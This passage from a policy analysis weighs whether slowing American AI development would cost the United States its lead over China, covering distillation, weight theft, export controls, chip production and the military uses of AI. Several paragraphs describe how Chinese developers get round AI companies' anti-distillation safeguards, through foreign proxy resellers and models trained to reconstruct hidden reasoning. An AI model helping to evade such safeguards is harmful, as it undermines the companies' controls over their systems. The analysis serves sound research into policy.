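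In the second kind, companies keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk does not call this pacing, since capabilities grow as fast as before. It predicts that the true gap, which includes unreleased models, will stay the same or even widen, because Chinese developers cannot train on the outputs of a model they cannot use. Suppose that American companies now release models two months after finishing them, that China trails the released models by 6.5 months, and that copying always closes half the gap between what Chinese developers could build alone and the best released model. If the companies then wait six months longer, China ends up 11.5 months behind the unreleased frontier instead of 8.5, but only 3.5 months behind the released one instead of 6.5. A government that relied on tests of public models might end the delay in the mistaken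 belief that China was catching up.

ChinaTalk also expects a slowdown to reduce American companies' revenue, which pays for the compute that sustains their lead, but it doesn't expect all of the lost revenue to go to Chinese competitors. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* gives a reason for doubt. American models' share of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many different models, fell from about 70% to about 30% in a year, which shows that those users will switch. But much of that traffic is cheap, and 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

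### How much distillation is worth

A developer distils a model by asking it a very large number of questions and training its own model to imitate the answers and, where possible, the reasoning. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. A Chinese developer that trains on the finished answers saves compute by skipping much of this trial and error. Anthropic says that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, and that Alibaba accounted for 151 million of them.

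IFP's estimate also shows how a follower's pace could be 0.75. If copying closes half the distance between China's home-grown capability and the American frontier, China's overall pace is the average of the pace of its own work, 1, and the leader's pace, 0.5. In general, if copying is worth X months and the present gap is 6.5 months, copying closes a share X / (6.5 + X) of that distance. With the leader at half pace, the follower's pace is 1 minus half that share.

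| Value of copying (months) | Follower's pace | Lead after 12 months | Months until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.9 | 17 |
| 6.5 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 26 |
| 9 | 0.71 | 4.0 | 31 |

These figures are illustrative too, and they probably overstate how well the slowing side does in the first months. China is half a year behind, so its developers could keep learning from existing American models for some time before a shortage of new ones affected them. If China kept its full pace for the first four months and then dropped to 0.75, the lead after a year would be 2.5 months instead of 3.5.

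Several estimates of the value of distillation are close to the third row. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. In a longer report on automated AI research, IFP says that countering distillation could add about seven months to the lead. It attributes this figure to an American industry estimate, and American companies would gain from a crackdown. 80,000 Hours says that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, but this restates IFP's 6.5 months, since a factor of four is two doublings.

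The evidence for IFP's estimate is thin. According to ChinaTalk, IFP calibrated it partly on distillation experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model. In an experiment of this kind, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. But the small model started out weak and DeepSeek had full access to the stronger one, so this large gain is weak evidence of how far copying can take a model that is already near the frontier. IFP's estimate also matches the measured gap almost exactly (13 − 6.5 = 6.5), but this is less reassuring than it looks, because anything else that helps Chinese developers make up for missing chips, such as better algorithms, would have to account for part of the same 6.5 months.

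Some specialists think distillation gets too much credit. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that training on frontier models' outputs is an efficient way to start a model off on reasoning, but denies that these outputs are the main driver of Chinese progress or that cutting off access would slow it much. Chan testified to a House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that outside customers cannot do distillation in the strict technical sense, because the companies do not reveal the necessary information. Chinese developers instead train on synthetic data, which every laboratory uses and which takes skill to use well.

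Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives a reason to doubt that Chinese ingenuity explains most of the missing months. Developers with more compute can run more experiments, and the most important innovations, including the modern language model and models that reason before answering, came from OpenAI and Google. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese innovations also spread to American companies, so they do little to close the gap. If ingenuity did explain most of the missing months, China would keep most of its pace when America slowed.

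Changes made in the autumn of 2026 come close to an experiment on how much distillation helps Chinese models. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says early evidence points to a 90% to 99% fall in the data distillers obtain, and OpenAI says its own testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If distillation narrows the gap by six months, Chinese models should fall visibly further behind in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months, from between three and six. But Washington tightened its chip rules at almost the same time, so if the gap widens, it will be unclear which change caused it.

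Until there is better evidence, it seems sensible to assume for planning that all copying is worth two to six months. On that assumption, the United States would lead by about two to three and a half months after a year at half pace, which is no larger than the error in measuring the lead. After six months at half pace, it would still lead by at least three and a half months, even if copying were worth nothing.

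If a crackdown on distillation stopped China from copying anything, China's lag would grow towards 13 months, but an American slowdown would no longer reduce its pace. Starting from a 13-month lead, a year at half pace would leave the United States seven months ahead, rather than the 3.5 months left if copying continues. Advocates of a slowdown therefore can't count both the longer lead from stopping distillation and the drag on China from having less to distil. The gap would also take time to widen, because Chinese developers would keep what they have already copied.

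### Other ways of following, and theft

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind. Much of this happens without copying model outputs. Leading companies pay high prices for new training environments and datasets, and months later the suppliers sell them more widely for much less. Followers can also see which methods worked and skip the experiments that failed, because researchers publish results and talk to one another. All these channels would slow down if the leader did, some after a delay.

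Sometimes a follower only needs to know that something is possible. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who says that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. This kind of knowledge is easy to pick up and almost impossible to withhold, but followers can't get it from an American developer that hasn't built the system.

Companies will find it hard to stop distillation completely. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their users' questions and the answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In programming, much of the useful material has to stay visible because customers need to see which files the model edits and which tests it runs. Chinese developers can check the resulting code themselves and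 train on what works. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies have to balance preventing misuse against giving customers easy access. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's measures might cost the company 5% to 7% of its revenue.

In the lead equation, the theft of a frontier model cuts the lead to almost nothing in one step, however fast each side is moving. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. IFP says that well-resourced states can already steal weights and that AI companies cannot prevent it. Longer release delays make theft more tempting, because more of the American lead then consists of unreleased models, which a rival can get only by stealing them.

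IFP wants government agencies to write security guidelines for the companies and to build a data centre that could withstand attacks by states. It cites an estimate from the research organisation RAND of $37–50 million for a small trial facility and $277–345 million for a full-sized one. Both are far less than a frontier developer spends on compute. A government that intends to slow its developers would do well to build such a facility first, because a slowdown gives thieves more time without reducing what they can steal.

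### Export controls over the next year or two

In a slowdown of a few months, how fast each side can go depends on the chips it already has or can rent at short notice, because no country can build a chip factory in that time. Rented chips are therefore the part of China's supply that American policy can change soonest. According to IFP, the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips it rented in Thailand.

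On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals. Anyone who supplies chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. Existing suppliers have 90 days to get one. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide a fifth of all Chinese AI compute but a third of what is suitable for training the most advanced models, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. By the end of 2028, Chinese developers would reach a given level of compute slightly more than a month later for every tenth of the rented compute that the rule stops. The six months in the title therefore correspond to stopping about half of the rented compute.

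The delay in capability would be shorter than those months of delay in compute. If Chinese developers lost the whole third of their compute tomorrow, the American compute advantage would rise from 16 to 1 to 24 to 1, which would add about two months to the capability lead by IFP's conversion. The effect would grow later, since Chinese companies had planned to rent much more. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in data centres in South-East Asia, roughly as much compute as China rents now.

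Enforcement is the largest uncertainty. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, and the biggest tenant of the largest Malaysian sites is probably ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States. President Trump has also pressed Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang, who resigned as chief executive during a scandal over espionage and diverted chips. Smuggling adds to the problem. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is under 3% of the 56 gigawatts of data centre capacity that ChinaTalk expects the United States to have by the end of 2026, but it is a lot for developers short of chips.

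Chinese companies already report difficulties. Tencent's president told analysts that its model training would slow down, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, and Alibaba's head said that its compute shortage could get worse over the next two years. Both companies are thought to have large stocks of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek, Moonshot and other small laboratories, which make several of China's best models, have fewer chips in reserve.

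Chip controls also make distillation less useful. IFP notes that a small model cannot learn everything a much larger one can do, so a developer without enough chips to train and run large models gains less from copying them. But a slowdown could weaken the controls. Chips are now so scarce that American customers buy any that do not go to China. If a slowdown capped the compute that American developers may use, chipmakers might have chips left over and would press harder for permission to export them.

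### China's own chips over five to ten years

China's own factories matter more in a longer slowdown. Their main problem is lithography, the process of printing circuits onto silicon with light. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet light, and since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have kept ASML from selling China the machines that use it. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet machines, which have to expose the same layer several times to print fine details. This takes longer and produces more faulty chips. IFP calls the best of these older machines the most significant chokepoint in making AI chips. They are still not under a China-wide ban, though the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would impose one.

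China is also short of memory, and American rules have banned sales of the fastest kind to China since December 2024. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei's output would rise from about 4% of Nvidia's now to about 14% in 2030, if Nvidia's stopped growing in 2028. If each side had only its own chips and could not copy the other, IFP's conversion would imply an American lead of about 15 months at the present ratio and about nine months at the 2030 ratio. Even in this scenario, China's chip industry would reduce the lead by only about a month and a half a year, whereas an American slowdown to half pace would reduce it by six months a year, again with no copying. China's chip industry therefore matters little in a one-year slowdown but a great deal in a ten-year one. Astral Codex Ten reports that China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production.

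People disagree about whether the controls bring that date forward. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) says that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to commit further to a fully self-reliant supply chain. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion piece, defends the old policy of allowing Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, on the grounds that it drew their business away from Chinese chip factories. Huang has argued that Nvidia should sell to China to keep its developers dependent on American technology. His company would profit from this, but the logic is sound as far as it goes, since a Chinese chipmaker with guaranteed customers can invest with more confidence.

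The opposing argument is that China wants its own chips whatever Washington does. The United States approved sales of the H200 to China in January 2026, and Beijing in effect blocked the imports to protect its own manufacturers. IFP notes that even China's present limited production has relied on American and allied machines, so stricter controls on those machines would slow self-sufficiency. For the next few years this looks like the better argument, because Chinese chipmakers lack machines and memory more than they lack customers, and extra orders do not produce either quickly. It is less convincing over ten years, since guaranteed demand for that long could pay for the development of Chinese machines. The lead that export controls provide is therefore probably largest in the next few years, which favours an early slowdown if there is to be one.

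A similar argument applies to copying. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, forbade its AI division to distil other companies' models. According to Chinese press reports cited in AI Under Heaven, one reason he gave was that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to overtake. If American restrictions forced other Chinese developers to stop distilling too, China would fall further behind at first but might become less dependent on American progress. In the lead equation, China's pace would then no longer fall when the United States slowed down.

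The Brussels Times concludes that China has little reason to accept limits now, because a slowdown would cap its progress just as its advantage in electricity began to matter. But that advantage is of little use without chips, and CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* argues that China is becoming more reliant on American technology to keep its place. A slowdown would therefore help China only if it used the extra time to end that reliance.

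### When AI speeds up its own development

A lead of a given number of months means a larger capability gap when progress is faster. A six-month lead equals about 7 points on Epoch's index at the normal pace and 3.5 at half pace. If AI takes over much of AI research and both sides advance four times as fast, a six-month lead equals 28 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A slowdown therefore shrinks both the lead in months and the capability gap that each month represents. A leader that loses three months during a slow period gives up much less than one that loses them during a fast period, and a rival that pulled slightly ahead would gain less.

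But a slowdown may also keep the leader from pulling away. If automated research doubled the American pace while China's stayed at 1, a lead of 6.5 months would grow to 12.5 in half a year. A slowdown that kept the lead at 6.5 months would forgo those six extra months. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's compute, and that this matters more as AI improves. When AI systems do the research, more chips mean more researchers and more experiments at the same time. He considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies remain divided. But according to the Hindustan Times, the largest American technology companies each have more advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined, which may answer that objection.

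This acceleration may not have started. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests show capability growing faster since its Mythos models, but that Epoch's independent measurements showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. The leader also might not be the only one to benefit. A rival that stole the weights of a model able to do AI research could use it to speed up its own work, although it would have fewer chips to run it on.

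The worst case for a slowdown by one country, or only by democracies, is that the leader slows just before reaching automated research and the follower gets there first. If the follower's pace then doubled while the leader stayed at half pace, the follower would gain 1.5 months on the leader every month. The leader could return to full speed, and its larger stock of chips would help it recover, but only if it noticed in time. Chinese developers may keep their best models private once those models can do research, in which case public tests would reveal the change late. A joint slowdown with inspections would reduce this danger. A leader that slows down alone has to rely on its intelligence services to detect the change, and needs to keep enough of its lead to cover the months that might take.

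## How an AI lead becomes military strength

A better AI model doesn't strengthen an army until its soldiers use it. Developers first have to build the model into a weapon or software, and the military has to buy it, train people to operate it, change how units fight and supply enough of it to matter. This takes weeks for some uses and more than ten years for others. The American lead in models is six or seven months, so a slowdown that shortened it by three months could matter a great deal in some kinds of fighting and hardly at all in others.

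### From a new model to a stronger force

The first step is approval. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the latest models reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release, because "speed wins". Approval has taken longer in practice. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to appear on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). It arrived on 31 August after months of security testing, and only for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026). Later versions may come closer to the target, because admitting a new supplier probably takes longer than updating a model already in use.

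Changing AI models is harder on classified networks, where one recent switch took about as long as the whole American lead over China. In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which would not let the armed forces use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other models by 10 September.

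Approval does not guarantee good use either. About 1.7 million of the Pentagon's three million staff tried GenAI.mil in its first nine months, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. But one official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. This is one person's impression, but if it is typical, the American armed forces would gain more from better access to existing models than from a few more months of lead.

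It can take years to build AI into the way an army fights. The Pentagon began the project behind Maven Smart System, its main targeting software, in 2017. The software puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and suggests which weapons could strike them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war. On the first day of the war with Iran in February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets.

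Much of this gain came from connecting data rather than from having the best model. Maven's founding director said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Language models came late to the project. Palantir, which builds Maven, and Anthropic announced their partnership on classified networks only in November 2024. An anonymous official credits language models with a further fivefold increase in targeting speed, but a country whose models are seven months behind could get most of that increase too.

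Faster targeting also has limits. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is about 340 a day, a third of the first day's rate, so the speed of finding targets probably did not limit the campaign for long. A strike on a primary school in Minab on the first day killed more than 170 people, most of them students, and American officials told the *New York Times* that an investigation had found the United States responsible. Whatever part software played in that strike, faster targeting leaves less time to catch such errors. According to an analysis in Defense One (2026), Maven improves tactics but has no mechanism to connect the targets to the aims of the war.

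New hardware takes much longer. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by GAO, Congress's auditor, finds that the most expensive American weapon programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. A faster route is supposed to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 relied on immature technology. According to GAO, the Army has worked on an augmented-reality headset for eight years, through three efforts, and soldiers still cannot use it in combat.

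Armies at war train and reorganise faster. Russia has cut the training of drone operators from three months to two, according to the Polish report *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* (Portal Obronny, 2026). Ukraine created a separate military branch for unmanned systems in 2024, and Russia took more than a year to do the same. Doctrine can matter more than equipment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of Blitzkrieg, in which the German army used motor vehicles and radios in a new way.

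Mass production is the last step in turning an AI lead into military strength. *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország* (Világgazdaság, 2026) reports that Russian factories can now make more than 15,000 first-person-view (FPV) drones a day, according to Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister. Making that many took a month in 2023. FPV drones are small attack drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera.

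| Step | Example | Time taken | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a new supplier's model for unclassified work | ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Months of testing | Tucker |
| Replace a supplier on classified networks | Anthropic's models | About 90% complete after six months | Vincent |
| Build AI into targeting | Maven, from founding to the war with Iran | About nine years | CSIS |
| Develop and deliver a major weapon | The costliest American programmes | More than 12 years on average | GAO |
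| Train operators | Russian drone pilots | Two months | Portal Obronny |
| Copy a rival's new type of force | Russia's unmanned branch | More than a year | Portal Obronny |
| Raise output thirtyfold | Russian FPV drones | About three years | Világgazdaság |

If conversion time means the months between a model's completion and its use in the field, then

lead in the field = lead in models + rival's conversion time − own conversion time.

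Suppose the United States leads China by seven months in AI development but needs 12 months to put a model to military use, while China needs six. The United States would then deploy the model one month before China deployed its equivalent. The 12-month and six-month figures are hypothetical, and nobody outside China knows how quickly its army adopts models.

A seven-month lead is worth about 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, but the United States loses 7 of them because it takes six months longer to turn models into military strength. If both countries halve their pace of AI development, the models are still 8 points apart, but the six-month delay takes away only 3.5 points. The American advantage in deployed military AI therefore grows from about 1 point to between 4 and 5. A joint slowdown helps the side with better models and slower adoption, which may well be the United States.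 If only the democracies slow down, their lead in models shrinks, though this affects military strength only after the conversion time has passed.

### Cyber operations

Cyber operations skip most of these steps. They need no new factories, and a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack already provides most of the capability needed. Anthropic claims that a government which controls a model with a new military capability can field it "in weeks, not years". This looks optimistic for targeting and drone swarms, given the Pentagon's experience, but it is believable for hacking.

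A short lead matters in cyber conflict because the first side to find a flaw can exploit it or repair it before the other side finds it. By the AI Security Institute's measure of the cyber lag, American defenders have roughly four to seven months to repair the flaws a new American model finds. Anthropic used this period by giving Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners first. The company quotes a Chinese analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening" its swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun.

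Suppose the operators of important systems need five months to install fixes for security flaws. With a lead of six and a half months, they finish a month and a half before a Chinese model can find the same flaws. If a slowdown in democracies cuts the lead to three and a half months, the systems are exposed for a month and a half. An attacker who gets in during that time may leave hidden access that lasts for years. The operators of power stations and hospitals often need far longer than five months to replace old equipment, and no plausible lead in models would give them enough time.

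A joint slowdown helps defenders on both sides because it gives them more time between jumps in hacking ability. The democracies probably gain more, since their companies and public services are heavily connected and their governments do not control most of the networks. But Chinese defenders would have more time too, which would make spying somewhat harder for the democracies.

Cyber operations could also decide a conventional battle. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that if both sides can penetrate each other's military networks, neither can be sure that its own systems will work, which makes starting a war a little less attractive. If only one side could remove every intruder from its own systems and shut down the enemy's communications, its conventional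 forces would become much more powerful, at least for a short time. Fearon doesn't know whether this is realistic, but it is one of the few ways a lead of months could change the result of a war, because an attacker needs the advantage only during the opening days.

### Drones and autonomous weapons

For drones, quantity matters more than a few months' difference in AI models. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, says Russia plans to make about 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026 (24 Канал, *Россия планирует произвести более 7 миллионов FPV-дронов в 2026 году*, 2026). The capacity Manturov claimed, 15,000 a day, would come to about 5.5 million a year. Both figures are several times the 1.4 million drones that President Putin gave as Russia's total for 2024 (VTC News, *Nga tăng tốc sản xuất máy bay không người lái*, 2026).

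Ukraine makes a similar number. Its National Security and Defence Council put capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year in early 2026, and the serviceman and former member of parliament Yegor Firsov expects 8 to 9 million this year, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). Output may be lower than capacity, and both countries have reasons to exaggerate. But deliveries have also risen steeply. By October the Ukrainian defence ministry had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). That is an increase of about 270%, not the 370% in the headline.

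Totals for the United States and China are much less certain. The Pentagon is trying to expand supply through a programme called Drone Dominance, under which it has ordered another 1,320 attack drones from a Ukrainian company. That is only one contract, but if Manturov is right, Russian factories could make as many in just over two hours. China's military output is not public, but Chinese factories make most of the world's small civilian drones, so China could probably outproduce the other three countries in a long war.

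Better AI cannot easily make up for such differences, because the number of hits is the number of drones multiplied by the share that reach their targets. If a fifth of drones now hit, perfect guidance would increase the number of hits only fivefold, whereas Russia says that it raised production thirtyfold in three years. Target-recognition software also has to run on a cheap chip inside the drone, so it cannot be a frontier model.

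A drone that can find its own target also keeps working when jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. One person can control several such drones, which helps armies that are short of people. Russia plans to enlarge its unmanned forces from 101,000 to 165,500 in 2026, and better autonomy would let it use more drones with fewer operators. In April President Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only ground robots and drones. Between armies with similar numbers of drones, a lead of several years in such systems could matter, but a lead of seven months would be hard to notice.

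If the AI transition is slow, the side that adds factories fastest gains most, and judging by general manufacturing capacity, that is probably China. Two things limit the damage to the democracies. First, Ukraine is on their side and has begun to export drones. Its first licence for finished combat drones for the US Army was issued in July 2026. Second, drones may help defenders more than attackers. Fearon expects better surveillance and targeting to favour defence because attackers have to cross open ground. There are exceptions, and he mentions Azerbaijan's use of drones to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But if he is right in general, large numbers of cheap drones would help Taiwan resist an invasion, provided it had them before the war began.

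### The survival of nuclear forces

The boldest military claim about AI is that it could make nuclear weapons useless to the side that falls behind. Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate after an enemy has attacked a country's nuclear forces. Missiles on submarines and moving trucks can survive such an attack because they are hard to find. AI might find them by combining faint signals from very many sensors, or it might perfect missile defence, so that the few missiles left after an attack would never arrive. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe both possibilities in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They cite the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner among those who think that the first country to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could take over the world. Fearon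 lists Aschenbrenner's essay and a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang among works that compare AI's military effects with those of nuclear weapons.

Fearon thinks this is very unlikely because the threatened country has many cheap ways to respond. It can use decoys, move its launchers at random, keep bombers in the air and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. It could even put missile submarines in large lakes, where an enemy's submarine hunters cannot follow. A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, since a country can deliver a nuclear weapon by other means. Russia, apparently worried about American missile defence, has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, and a desperate government could try to smuggle warheads into enemy cities.

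The attacker also needs almost everything to work the first time. If a country had 100 launchers and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% each, it would be about 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one launcher survives and could destroy a city. These odds hold only if the failures are independent. If the attacker used the same method to find every launcher, the chance of complete success would be higher, but one unnoticed mistake could ruin the whole attack. The attacker could not learn the true odds in advance, because nobody can rehearse such a strike on a real opponent.

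Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that many Chinese nuclear systems, like Russian and American ones, are not networked, so they are hard to disrupt with cyberattacks. Together these arguments seem to count strongly against the idea that a lead of months, or even a few years, would let one great power disarm another. But Fearon's reply depends on the threatened country having time to respond. That country can disperse launchers and disconnect computers within weeks, but it needs years to build submarines or new types of missile. If AI improved sensors very quickly, a country with a small arsenal could be vulnerable before it finished adapting.

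A slow transition makes it less likely that either side could use AI to escape the other's nuclear deterrent. This helps China more than the United States because China's arsenal is smaller. It is a loss for anyone who hoped democracies would use AI to escape nuclear deterrence, but a small one if Fearon is right that they could not have done so anyway. Both sides also benefit if they are less afraid of losing their nuclear forces, because even an unfounded fear of this can be an incentive to strike first.

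If nuclear deterrence survives, a large conventional lead is worth less than it seems. Fearon points out that North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can neither invade it safely nor force it to give up its nuclear weapons. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. AI could still matter in a fight over territory that neither side would risk its cities for, or at the start of a war that one side hoped to win quickly. Fearon's example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which better targeting disables American forces in the western Pacific early on.

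### Authoritarian and democratic armies

Rulers who fear their own generals often make their armies worse at using new equipment, so an authoritarian government may have no advantage in getting its army to use AI. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge compares armies with similar resources, including those of North and South Vietnam. Governments that fear a coup promote officers for loyalty, restrict large exercises, keep decisions at the top and discourage units from talking to one another. North Vietnam was authoritarian but did not fear a coup, and its army fought well. Saddam Hussein's army improved late in the war with Iran, after he relaxed some of these controls.

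This suggests that the type of government matters less than whether the ruler trusts the army. Xi Jinping has repeatedly purged senior officers, so the People's Liberation Army (PLA) may have some of these problems. Officers who are afraid to report failures would also feed false information into any AI system that relies on their reports. But AI could help a suspicious ruler, because sensors can send data directly to the capital and officers can't recruit autonomous weapons into a plot. Over a long transition, AI might therefore remove part of the handicap that Talmadge describes. CSET makes the related point that authoritarian states may have more data because they already watch their populations closely.

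Democracies have no clear overall advantage in honest reporting and fast procurement. GAO publishes the Pentagon's failures every year, which a Chinese auditor could hardly do, but the average delivery time has still risen above 12 years. Ukraine, also a democracy, approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, or about 190 a month. The most obvious difference is that Ukraine is fighting for survival, while an army at peace can postpone decisions without losing a battle, whatever kind of government it serves.

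Willingness to let machines make decisions isn't closely tied to the type of government either. Russia and Ukraine use drones that can identify and attack targets without explicit human permission, according to Arbel and Tokson. In his January strategy, Hegseth tells the American armed forces to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. In June Trump ordered a new directive on autonomous weapons.

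The clearest difference is that private companies in a democracy can refuse to cooperate. The Pentagon lost months of work in its dispute with Anthropic, although by May it had signed agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, now says that relying on a single supplier was a mistake and that soldiers who use Maven prefer the newer ChatGPT to Claude. Michael is a party to the dispute, but if he is right, the American armed forces lost little in the end, and using several suppliers is safer than relying on one.

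Chinese companies have much less freedom to refuse their government. Anthropic says the PLA already buys commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Anthropic may be biased, since it wants tighter restrictions on China, and a purchase does not prove that soldiers use the system well. Still, the claim is plausible because DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so the PLA can run the models on closed networks without waiting for a foreign supplier or negotiating terms of use. The Russian army could do the same. Being a few months behind the frontier matters little for most military purposes.

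### When a lead would be decisive

A lead in AI would give one side decisive military superiority only if that side could put new capabilities to use before its rival could copy, steal or counter them. The advantage would have to come mostly from software, or AI would have to cut the time needed to build weapons from years to months. The leader would also have to overcome its rival's nuclear forces, or fight over something its rival would not risk nuclear war for. At the present speed of progress, a seven-month lead meets these conditions only in narrow cases, such as a surprise cyberattack at the start of a short war.

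Much faster progress would make decisive superiority more likely. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, predict that without an agreement to slow down, AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, seven months would bring nearly six years of ordinary progress. Fearon objects that factories, exercises and decisions within large organisations still take time, however good the ideas are. He therefore thinks the largest military gain may go to whichever state uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient. Robots could eventually weaken his objection, but building them would also take time.

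Arbel and Tokson doubt that even fast progress would give a lasting lead. They argue that knowledge about AI spreads too easily, and that self-improving AI would run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. In their view, a country could win the race permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening the rival into submission. Any of these would be a catastrophe in itself and could lead to nuclear war.

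Their case is convincing on permanent dominance but weaker on temporary advantages, since a country can do a lot of damage in the months before its rival catches up. They also acknowledge that leads have lasted for decades in two technologies, stealth aircraft and advanced lithography. Both depend on factories, heavy investment and skills learned on the job, which are much harder to copy than a model.

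## Rapid shifts in power as a cause of war

A lead in AI can cause a war even if it would never determine who won, because governments act on what they expect. A state that thinks its rival will soon be much stronger may start a preventive war while it still has a fair chance of winning. Levy distinguishes this from pre-emptive war, in which the attackers do not want war but feel that they have no choice. A slowdown changes how fast relative power shifts and in whose favour, so it also changes the risk of preventive war.

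### The commitment problem

War is costly, so two states can in principle always find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argues that one reason they sometimes fail to agree is that a rising state cannot bind itself. It can promise not to demand more once it is stronger, but nobody can hold it to that promise. The declining state may therefore attack to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects an invasion.

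Fearon's main example is 1914. German leaders accepted a serious risk of war partly because Russian military power was growing. A stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans without attacking Germany or Austria, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise not to do so. Powell (2006) shows that the same logic applies to coups and civil wars. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides together would save by not fighting.

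Fearon's model gives an exact condition. Suppose that the disputed good is worth 1 per period, that a period is a year, and that the winner of a war keeps the good for ever. Let d be the discount factor, meaning the value today of 1 received next year. Let c be the declining state's one-off cost of war, and p1 and p2 its chances of winning now and next year, after which its chances stay the same. Owning the good for ever is worth 1/(1 − d), so fighting now is worth

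p1/(1 − d) − c.

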